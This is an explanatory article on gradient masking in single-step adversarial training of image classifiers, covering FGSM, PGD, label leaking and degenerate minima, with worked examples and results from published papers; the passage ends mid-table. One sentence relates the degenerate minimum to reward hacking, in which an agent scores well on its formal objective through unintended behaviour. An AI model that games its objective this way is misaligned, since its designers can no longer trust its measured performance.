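# Gradient masking in single-step adversarial training: label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

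## Background: one-step attacks, iterative attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to make an image classifier resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered image with its correct label. Single-step adversarial training, the version that needs the least computation, computes each alteration from one gradient. The network can learn to resist this single-step attack while remaining vulnerable to attacks that take several steps. Researchers call the underlying condition gradient masking.

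An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that is very close to an ordinary input x, under some chosen distance measure, but that the network assigns to a class other than the true class of x (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, give the example of a photograph of a pig that a network classifies as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint to see.

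Work on single-step training mostly measures distance by the largest change to any one pixel value. The attacker may raise or lower every pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may shift by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The budget is a crude model of a real attacker. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) remark that robustness of this kind is not an end goal for secure machine learning. They use it as the standard setting for exposing the limits of earlier training methods and testing their own.

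### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's prediction for image x moves away from the true label y. Nothing in that objective mentions an attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put one in by replacing the loss at x with the worst loss anywhere in the budget:

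min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

E is the average over images and labels, and δ is the perturbation, with one number per pixel value. The attack performs the inner maximisation, and training performs the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

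That guarantee holds for the true maximum of the loss over δ. Training uses the δ that its own attack finds, and single-step training fails when the loss at that δ is well below the maximum.

In practice, each round of training finds a δ for every image in a batch, holds it fixed, and updates the weights on x + δ. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation: under smoothness conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximising point. Neural networks break those conditions, since common components are not differentiable everywhere, and the attack finds only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the adversarial loss still fell steadily when they trained with a strong attack. The argument is weaker for weaker attacks, because their δ can be far from the maximiser that the theorem requires.

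### One gradient step

The quickest way to attack is to pretend that the loss is a straight-line function of the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived their attack this way. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that gᵢ is the slope of the loss along pixel i. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

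The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Each product involves one pixel only, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs only one gradient. It moves a pixel with a small slope as far as one with a steep slope, because the budget limits each pixel separately and changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

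As a worked example, a classifier takes an image with three pixels, computes the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, and predicts class A when s is positive and class B when it is negative. The image under attack belongs to class A, the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the budget is ε = 0.1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | 1 | |
| Original image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
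| Gradient of the loss | −1.20 | 0.80 | −0.40 | |
| FGSM perturbation | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | change of −0.6 |
| Attacked image | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The score drops from 0.4 to −0.2, and the prediction flips to class B. The drop of 0.6 is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 6, and no other perturbation within the budget lowers the score as much. For instance, moving the third pixel up instead of down gives a score of 0.0.

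The step finds the worst allowed perturbation for this classifier even though the logistic loss is curved, because the loss rises whenever the score falls and the score is linear in the pixels. The curvature does make the straight-line estimate of the new loss too low, at 0.75 instead of 0.80. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the same case on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their logistic regression told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, which rose to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

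They also explained why invisible changes can affect the score so much. If the weights have average size m and the image has n values, the attack moves the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with the same average weight size, its score moves about a thousand times as far as the three-pixel image's. Random noise moves the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel.

FGSM uses the slope at the centre of the box of allowed perturbations to guess where in the box the loss is highest. Deep networks are not linear, so this guess can be wrong. Suppose that, along one pixel with ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + δ − 300δ³. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = +0.1, where the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The maximum within the allowed range is 0.7, at δ = −0.1, in the direction opposite to the gradient.

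How often this happens depends on the budget ε. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to what a stronger attack finds, which makes FGSM reasonable to train against. This is not a safe assumption for larger ε.

There is a variant that never uses the true label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the class k to which the network gives the lowest probability and stepped toward it:

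δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, k))

The symbol ∇ₓ denotes the gradient with respect to the input, and the sign is negative because the attacker wants to lower the loss for class k. This least-likely-class step works toward the inner maximum only indirectly, but it gave Kurakin and colleagues some of their best results in one-step training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It also avoids label leaking, in which an attack computed from the true label leaves a detectable trace of that label in the image.

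### Many small steps

The obvious repair for a bad straight-line guess is to make the guess more often. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps and computes a fresh gradient after each. For an image x with label y, a step size α and N steps, it runs as follows:

1. Set δ to zero, or draw each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute g, the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input.
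3. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(g).
4. Clip every δᵢ back into the interval from −ε to ε, and keep the pixels of x + δ within their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete.

PGD-10 means ten steps. With N = 1, α = ε and a zero start, the procedure is FGSM again.

The random start can determine whether PGD finds the maximum. On the cubic loss above, PGD with α = 0.02 starting from δ = 0 climbs to a small local peak near δ = 0.03 and oscillates around it, with a loss of about 0.52. This is higher than the loss FGSM reaches but below the maximum of 0.7 at δ = −0.1. A random start falls to the left of δ = −0.033 one time in three, and PGD then reaches the maximum. Ten independent starts would all miss it about 2% of the time.

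Mądry and colleagues found that real networks were better behaved than this toy example. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, both for ordinary networks and for those they had trained against PGD. They concluded that PGD finds about as high a loss as any attack can using gradients alone, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. But the clustering depends on the particular trained weights, and other weights can produce a loss surface like the cubic.

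Their CIFAR-10 network, which they trained with 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8 (in pixel levels), classified 87.3% of test images correctly without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A gap of about ten points between the two attacks is normal for a network that trained well. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little unless the attack is named.

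PGD can overestimate robustness too, partly because its step size is fixed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks without tuning: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient-based method called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. On over 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models.

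### What the attack costs during training

Nearly all the computation in adversarial training goes into gradients. Each gradient takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the derivatives. Ordinary training needs one gradient per image, for the weight update. A one-step attack adds one more, with respect to the pixels, and an N-step attack adds N. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) estimates that PGD training takes N + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch takes 50,000 gradients in ordinary training, 100,000 with FGSM and 550,000 with PGD-10.

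Measured training times follow the count only loosely, because they also depend on the hardware, the code and the length of training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that 7-step training of a large CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one graphics card. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) cut the 7-step time to 69 minutes with a smaller network and a faster training recipe, and its single-step runs with the same kind of recipe took about 12 minutes. The most recent comparison, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), trained each method on the same architecture for 100 passes through CIFAR-10. FGSM took 1,996 seconds and PGD took 6,954, about 3.5 times as long.

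PGD is still the standard method, and a factor of 3.5 is tolerable on a small dataset. It is harder to accept with large images and networks, or when a researcher must repeat a run dozens of times for tuning. Kurakin and colleagues were already spreading their one-step ImageNet training over 50 machines. If one gradient gave as much robustness as seven or ten, hardly anyone would compute the rest.

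Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first reason to think that it could. They trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss under FGSM, and its error on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, so the improvement depended on using the gradient to choose the perturbation. However, the test used the same kind of one-step attack as the training.

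### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when following them no longer leads an attacker to the adversarial examples that exist nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named the phenomenon, referring to defences that build a model without useful gradients, for example by using a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a neural network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence as masked when the gradient at the input is a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie, which includes gradients that exist but are misleading. The cubic loss fits this description because its gradient at the image is well defined but points away from the worst perturbation.

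Gradient masking makes adversarial examples harder to find from a model's gradients, but it doesn't remove them. An attacker can still train a substitute model, compute perturbations on it, and use them against the original model. In the 2016 experiments, one network was adversarially trained at ε = 0.15 and attacked at ε = 0.3. Perturbations computed on the network itself fooled it 10% of the time, while perturbations from a substitute fooled it 39% of the time. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without, so the network's own gradients were failing to lead to adversarial examples that existed. When the network was trained at ε = 0.3, the difference nearly disappeared (0.9% against 1.3%), so adversarial training does not always cause gradient masking.

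Athalye and colleagues turned such anomalies into a list of warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks that don't use gradients beat those that do, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, or allowing larger perturbations doesn't make attacks succeed more often. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was among the methods that showed no sign of the problem.

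Those seven defences masked gradients by design, through components that were random or had no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues distinguish them from models that learn to mask gradients during training, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also notes networks that mask their gradients without any design feature that causes it. Single-step adversarial training can produce such networks because it computes its attack from the gradient of the model it is training. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, the same weights influence both the minimisation and the maximisation. A low training loss can mean either that no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or that such perturbations exist but one gradient step no longer finds them.

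Training can weaken the attack even though no single update is computed to do so. Each update holds δ fixed, and the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, the gradient does not account for how the attack will change with the model's weights. But the next batch's perturbations are computed from the new weights, and weights that happen to yield weak perturbations also yield a low loss. The change can be abrupt, as in catastrophic overfitting, where robust accuracy under PGD falls to near zero while accuracy under the training attack stays high.

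## Label leaking: how the true label gets into the attacked image

Label leaking shows up as higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, even though an attack should cause errors. Kurakin and colleagues found it when they trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet with FGSM. The trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean validation images and up to 88.7% of the same images after an FGSM attack.

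### The ImageNet result

Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each 32-image training batch with attacked versions. They drew a new ε for each attacked image, up to 16 pixel levels, because networks they had trained at a single ε resisted only that ε. They trained a second network with the least-likely-class step, which does not use the true label. They tested each network on 50,000 validation images, using the same kind of attack it was trained on.

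| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely-class step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The second network lost about four to five points under attack, which is plausible for a classifier that resists a weak attack well. The first gained 12 points at ε = 8, so FGSM must have turned at least about 6,000 misclassified images into correctly classified ones. Kurakin and colleagues treat any ratio of attacked to clean accuracy above 1 as evidence of a defective attack, since a working attack cannot raise accuracy.

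The definition of label leaking applies to individual images. A label has leaked if and only if the model correctly classifies the image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image attacked without it. Accuracy on attacked images exceeds accuracy on clean images only when enough labels leak. The definition doesn't specify which label-free attack to use for the comparison, so the number of leaked labels can depend on that choice.

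Other papers define label leaking by its symptoms. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) defines it as higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) defines it as higher accuracy at large perturbations than at small ones. A network can meet the second definition without meeting the first.

Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with FGSM two years earlier. They found label leaking there too, most of all at ε = 0.3, with 79 cases among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the effect before because the attack caused far more errors than label leaking removed, so the error rate on attacked images was still above the clean error rate at all seven values of ε that they list, from 0.05 to 0.5.

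### How the perturbation carries the label

A linear classifier with two classes shows how the label gets in. Let the label y be +1 for class A and −1 for class B, let the score be s = w·x + b, and let the loss be log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −y · w / (1 + eʸˢ)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the gradient depends only on y and w. The FGSM perturbation is therefore

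δ = −ε · y · sign(w)

Only two perturbations are possible, and one is the negative of the other. For the three-pixel classifier in the background section, with weights 3, −2 and 1 and ε = 0.1, every class A image receives (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and every class B image receives (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1). Anyone who could tell which pattern was added would know the true label without looking at the original image.

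The linear classifier itself cannot exploit this pattern, because FGSM always lowers y·s, the score in favour of the true class. Exploiting it requires a nonlinear component that responds to the perturbation and stays inactive on clean images.

We can easily build one by adding a fourth pixel and a new term to the score. The pixel is 0.5 in every clean image, like a grey border, and has a weight of 0.01. This weight barely affects the score, but FGSM still moves the pixel by the full ε, to 0.4 for class A and 0.6 for class B. The new term is zero while the pixel is within 0.05 of 0.5. Below 0.45 it grows by 20 per unit of darkening, and above 0.55 it falls by 20 per unit of brightening, so it contributes +1 at 0.4 and −1 at 0.6. Because the term is flat around 0.5, it doesn't change the gradient at the clean image, and FGSM computes the same perturbation as it would without the term.

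For the class A image from the background section, the scores come out as follows.

| Perturbation (ε = 0.1) | Fourth pixel | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 0.8 | A |
| PGD-10 with α = 0.02, zero start | 0.46 | −0.2 | B |
| Worst within the budget | 0.6 | −1.2 | B |

FGSM makes the classifier more confident in the right answer and can even correct its mistakes. A class A image with a clean score of −0.1, which the classifier assigns to B, scores 0.3 after the attack and is classified as A. If the attacker uses the predicted label B instead, the same image scores −0.5 and is still classified as B, so its label has leaked according to the definition. The extra term also makes the classifier more vulnerable, because the worst perturbation now includes the fourth pixel's signal for the wrong class.

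In deep networks, the sign pattern varies from image to image, and ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of two. Kurakin and colleagues believe the one-step transformation is still simple and predictable enough for a network to learn to recognise. They inferred this from the conditions under which the effect appeared, and did not isolate the pattern itself. Researchers studying self-information in perturbations later looked for the pattern more directly.

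One of those conditions was that the attack used the true label. A label-free attack uses only the image and the weights to compute its perturbation, so the attacked image cannot contain any information about the true label that the clean image lacked. In the two-class example, the perturbation reveals only the classifier's prediction. This explains why the effect vanished in their experiments when they switched to label-free attacks.

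Label leaking also vanished with iterative attacks, even though they use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues presume that the output of many steps is more varied and harder to predict. That cannot be true for a purely linear classifier, because its gradient has the same sign everywhere and PGD ends at the same corner as FGSM. The four-pixel example suggests a second reason. Once the fourth pixel passes 0.45, the next gradient includes the extra term, and PGD moves the pixel back. FGSM doesn't make this correction because it never computes a gradient at a point where the term is active.

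### Which one-step attack to train with

If the true label causes label leaking, the natural fix is to use the predicted label instead. Kurakin and colleagues tried this and several other one-step perturbations. They trained each network below for 90,000 updates, then tested it with ordinary FGSM, which uses the true label.

| Perturbation in training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
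| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Step to raise the entropy of the prediction | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step toward a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Step toward the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
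| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

The FGSM row has the highest score, but label leaking inflates it. Among the other methods, steps toward a random or least likely class did best, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Raising the entropy, making the network less certain without choosing a class, helped about half as much. Random signs did not help.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training with two attacks that use the size of the gradient instead of its sign. One scales the gradient so that the whole perturbation has length ε, which leaves most pixels nearly unchanged. The other scales it so that the pixel with the largest gradient moves by ε and the others move less. Accuracy at ε = 16 was 22.5% and 25.0%, respectively. They tested both networks with the least-likely-class step, so these figures are not directly comparable with the table.

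Training with the predicted label raised accuracy at ε = 2 from 40.7% to only 43.2%. This is surprising because FGSM with the predicted label and FGSM with the true label are the same attack whenever the network's prediction is correct. This network classified 76.4% of clean validation images correctly, so on about three quarters of them the test attack was the kind it had trained against, yet its accuracy fell by at least 33 points. Label leaking can explain why accuracy in the FGSM row is too high, but not why it is so low in this row. Kurakin and colleagues do not explain this result.

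### Leaking without true labels in training

A network that never trains on label-bearing perturbations can still classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, though on this account it should have no reason to learn the pattern. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class step. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean test images, 86.0% under FGSM at ε = 2, and 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16.

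Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder version, which they also attributed to label leaking. Their network trained on the least-likely-class step became more accurate as ε grew, but only over part of the range and under some of the one-step test attacks.

Na and colleagues argue that leaking is a natural result of one-step training, whichever label the training attack uses. FGSM works only while the loss keeps rising along the direction set by the clean image's gradient, so they measured the correlation between that gradient and the gradient at the attacked image. They used smaller, 20-layer networks and averaged over 128 test images. In the adversarially trained networks, the correlation fell faster along the attack direction than along random directions, and under FGSM it turned slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3 pixel levels. They reason that where the correlation is negative,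 a longer step along the original gradient lowers the loss, and accuracy rises.

They also found that the gradients at the FGSM image and at the least-likely-class image stayed similar. This would explain why training against one attack protects against the other, and why a network can respond to FGSM perturbations as if it had trained on them.

The correlation was negative only up to ε = 3, or 4 in a variant that also penalised differences between the network's internal responses to clean and attacked images, whereas the accuracy of 95.2% was at ε = 16. Part of this gap may come from the measure itself. FGSM moves along the sign of the gradient, not the gradient itself, and the loss can rise along one of these directions while falling along the other. In the four-pixel example, the score for the true class climbs throughout the second half of the step, although the cosine between the gradients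 at the two ends is still positive, at about 0.18. Na and colleagues also tracked the true class's score directly, and in the variant network it rose with ε over part of the range up to 10.

In a broader test, Wang and Zhang (2018, *Bilateral Adversarial Training*) trained CIFAR-10 networks only on attacked images at ε = 8, then tested them with FGSM using the true label.

| Attack in training | Clean | FGSM |
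|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% |
| Least-likely-class step | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| Step toward the most confusing class | 86.4% | 70.7% |
| FGSM after a random start | 89.8% | 55.8% |

The FGSM network is the most extreme case here. It correctly classified nearly every attacked image but little more than half of the clean ones, as expected if it had learned to rely on the perturbation. The least-likely-class network was also more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Both networks' accuracy fell to 0% under 7-step PGD.

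The results in the lower half of the table are harder to explain with the original account. FGSM after a random start uses the true label. So does the step toward the most confusing class, which is the most probable class other than the true one. On a misclassified image, that class is the network's wrong prediction. Neither of the networks trained with these attacks gained accuracy under FGSM. Using the true label in the training attack is therefore neither necessary for leaking nor enough to cause it.

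The test attack used the true label in every clear case of accuracy above the clean level. Suppose that the loss surface bends, so that a full step away from a class ends where the network predicts that class again. An attack that uses the predicted label then restores the network's original prediction, right or wrong, and accuracy recovers to about the clean level. An attack that uses the true label also corrects images the network originally misclassified, so accuracy can rise above the clean level.

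The figures from Na and colleagues fit this. Under the least-likely-class step, which doesn't use the true label, their network's accuracy also rose with ε, from 88.3% to 90.7%, but it exceeded the clean accuracy of 92.3% only under FGSM. A bend in the loss accounts for the rise with ε, and the information in the true label accounts for the excess over clean accuracy, though in the four-pixel classifier a single term produces both effects.

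*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) also points to images that the network already misclassifies. It connects catastrophic overfitting with what it calls label flipping, in which attacked images lose much of their effect, and attributes the flipping largely to attacks on such misclassified images.

The network must also learn more than how to read a label from the perturbation. If that were all it learned, its perturbations would still fool other networks as often as before. Na and colleagues tested an ordinary 20-layer network on FGSM images made with two other networks at ε = 16. It classified 16.2% of the images correctly when they came from another ordinary network and 31.6% when they came from an adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradient had become less useful for attacking any network, which Tramèr and colleagues also found on ImageNet.

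### Which label to use

For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend the step toward a random or least likely class. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* instead uses FGSM, because it did more damage than either alternative, both to an ordinary network and to networks trained on each of the three attacks. Wang and Zhang also consider the least-likely-class step too weak, since a small perturbation can rarely turn an image into something that looks very different. They recommend the most confusing class with a random start, but this combination still leaked labels badly when they trained with a single step at larger budgets, such as 12 or 16 pixel levels.

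*PixelDefend* (2017) used the predicted label in its adversarial training to prevent leaking, though the ImageNet comparison gives reason to doubt that choice. Changing the label is at best a partial remedy in training, because Wang and Zhang's least-likely-class network still scored about 5 points higher under FGSM than on clean images. Later methods, including a 2025 technique that Pan and Yao cite as "label information elimination", try to remove label information from the training examples.

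Kurakin and colleagues advise against using the true label in FGSM when evaluating a model, and suggest using the predicted label instead. The *attacks module* of CleverHans, a software library of attacks, follows this advice. Its FGSM uses the model's prediction unless the user supplies a label, and the documentation gives label leaking as the reason.

If the network already misclassifies an image, an attack that uses the predicted label pushes the network away from its wrong answer and may accidentally correct it. The safest approach is to count every error on a clean image as an error under attack. Accuracy under attack then cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the choice of label doesn't matter for the remaining images because their predicted and true labels are the same.

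Neither precaution makes the one-step attack stronger. If a network's loss rises and then falls within the perturbation budget, the network will still score close to its clean accuracy under this attack and look robust. The least-likely-class network in the first table was no more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, yet iterative attacks defeated it.

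## Models that resist one step and fail against many

The clearest early case of the failure comes from ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained their main network on the least-likely-class step, and it classified about 74% of images correctly under that attack at every budget from 2 to 16 pixel levels. They then tested it against an iterative version of the attack, which moved each pixel one level at a time toward the least likely class and recomputed the gradient after every move, for up to 20 moves. They compared the network with an ordinary Inception v3.

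| Network | Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Adversarially trained | One step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary | Iterative | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Iterative | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44 points against the single-step attack but by less than one point against the iterative attack. Under another iterative attack, an iterative form of FGSM, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at all four perturbation budgets (23.2% compared with 25.9% at ε = 16).

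Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but they saw no benefit and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They found it somewhat reassuring that iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks. Of the iterative least-likely-class images that fooled one Inception v3, only 13% fooled a second copy with different starting weights, compared with 56% for FGSM. An attacker without access to the network would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the network appeared to resist, but this argument depended on the one-step robustness being real.

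### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr and colleagues explain the failure by writing out the problem that single-step training solves. The FGSM perturbation takes the place of the worst one:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y) ], where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

Because g also depends on θ, the problem has at least two very different kinds of global minimum if the network is flexible enough. One is a robust model, for which

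L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y) ≈ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

No perturbation within the budget gives this model a high loss. The other kind is the degenerate minimum, where the one-step attack is weak:

L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y) ≪ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The loss at the FGSM image can be close to zero here too.

The cubic loss from the background section shows how training can drift toward the degenerate kind. For one pixel with ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + δ − cδ³. Its slope at δ = 0 is 1 for every c, so FGSM always moves the pixel to δ = +0.1.

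| c | Loss without an attack | Loss under FGSM | Highest loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A weight update holds δ fixed at +0.1, so an update that increases c lowers the training loss and raises the worst-case loss by the same amount. Mixing clean images into the batch would not prevent this, because increasing c doesn't change the clean loss. A real network can also reduce its loss in ways that lower the whole curve, but the training loss alone can't be used to tell these changes from the harmful ones.

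*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in real single-step training, too, the attack lowers the loss for some of the training images. A few such images appear even before catastrophic overfitting begins.

Tramèr and colleagues relate the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective by behaving in ways its designer did not intend.

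### Evidence that training weakens the attack

To test the explanation, Tramèr and colleagues examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 and a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, trained in the same way. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss under the least-likely-class step with the highest loss an iterative attack could find. For an ordinary Inception v3, the single step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on average, which they considered good enough for training, but it reached only 7% for the adversarially trained version. For the larger network, the figures were 17% before adversarial training and 8% after. The true ratios could be lower, since the iterative attack may also miss the maximum.

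Adversarial training also changed the direction of the attack. If the loss were linear, one step and many steps would produce nearly the same perturbation, and the cosine between the two would be close to 1. The average cosine was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

The average length of the gradient was greater in the trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so an almost flat loss surface around each image does not explain why the trained network's gradients are uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues plotted this network's loss along its own signed gradient and along a perpendicular direction taken from another network. The surface curves sharply very close to the image, and its slope there is a poor guide to where the loss is high farther away.

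They then tested perturbations computed on one network against another. The table gives error rates, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack. The attack is the least-likely-class step at ε = 16, computed either on the target network itself or on an ordinary Inception v4.

| Target network | No attack | Computed on the target | Computed on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
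| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

Using a network's own weights makes a one-step attack much stronger against ordinary networks but weaker against adversarially trained ones. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 itself raise its error by less than 5 percentage points, while those computed on Inception v4 raise it by 14. This undermines the earlier hope that adversarial training would protect against attackers without access to the weights, since they can use the one-step perturbations that transfer best.

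In the other direction, perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% on Inception v4, while those from the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused 31.1%. Adversarial training had made the perturbations weaker, as in the transfers that Na and colleagues measured.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between images. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that were all partly aligned with the gradient and fooled the trained Inception v3. At budgets of 10 and 16 levels, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others, so the gradient was useless for most images but still very informative for a minority.

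Later work looked at when the masking begins. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in single-step training, but that PGD raises it much more as training continues, when plots of the loss surface also show sharp curvature. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes the masking to overfitting on one-step examples during the initial stages of training. Tramèr and colleagues consider the degenerate minimum subtler than simple overfitting, because the network's perturbations are weak when transferred to other models. Both views can hold if overfitting first pushes a network toward the degenerate minimum, but memorising the training attack would not by itself explain the transfer results.

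### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading curvature is confined to a small region around the image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It moves every pixel up or down by α at random and spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step from the new point:

x′ = x + α · sign(n), where n is random noise

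x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

The attack still needs only one gradient. In the least-likely-class version, the attacker replaces y with that class and reverses the sign of the gradient step.

In their experiments α was ε/2, so a pixel moves by the full ε when its random move and its gradient move agree, and returns to its original value when they disagree. If the random signs are unrelated to the gradient, about half the pixels end up unchanged. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the gradient contributes less to the perturbation than in FGSM, but the random move improves the chance of finding a direction that escapes the masking.

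The cubic loss with c = 300 shows the trade-off. The random step moves the pixel to δ = +0.05 or δ = −0.05. The slope is −1.25 at both points, so the gradient step then moves it left, to 0 or −0.1. The losses there are 0.5 and 0.7, an average of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for FGSM. Two gradient steps of 0.05 do worse than the random version, even though they take twice as many gradient computations. They move the pixel right to +0.05 and then back to 0, where the loss is 0.5.

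The adversarially trained Inception v3 produced the same order on ImageNet. The table again gives error rates at ε = 16.

| Target network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
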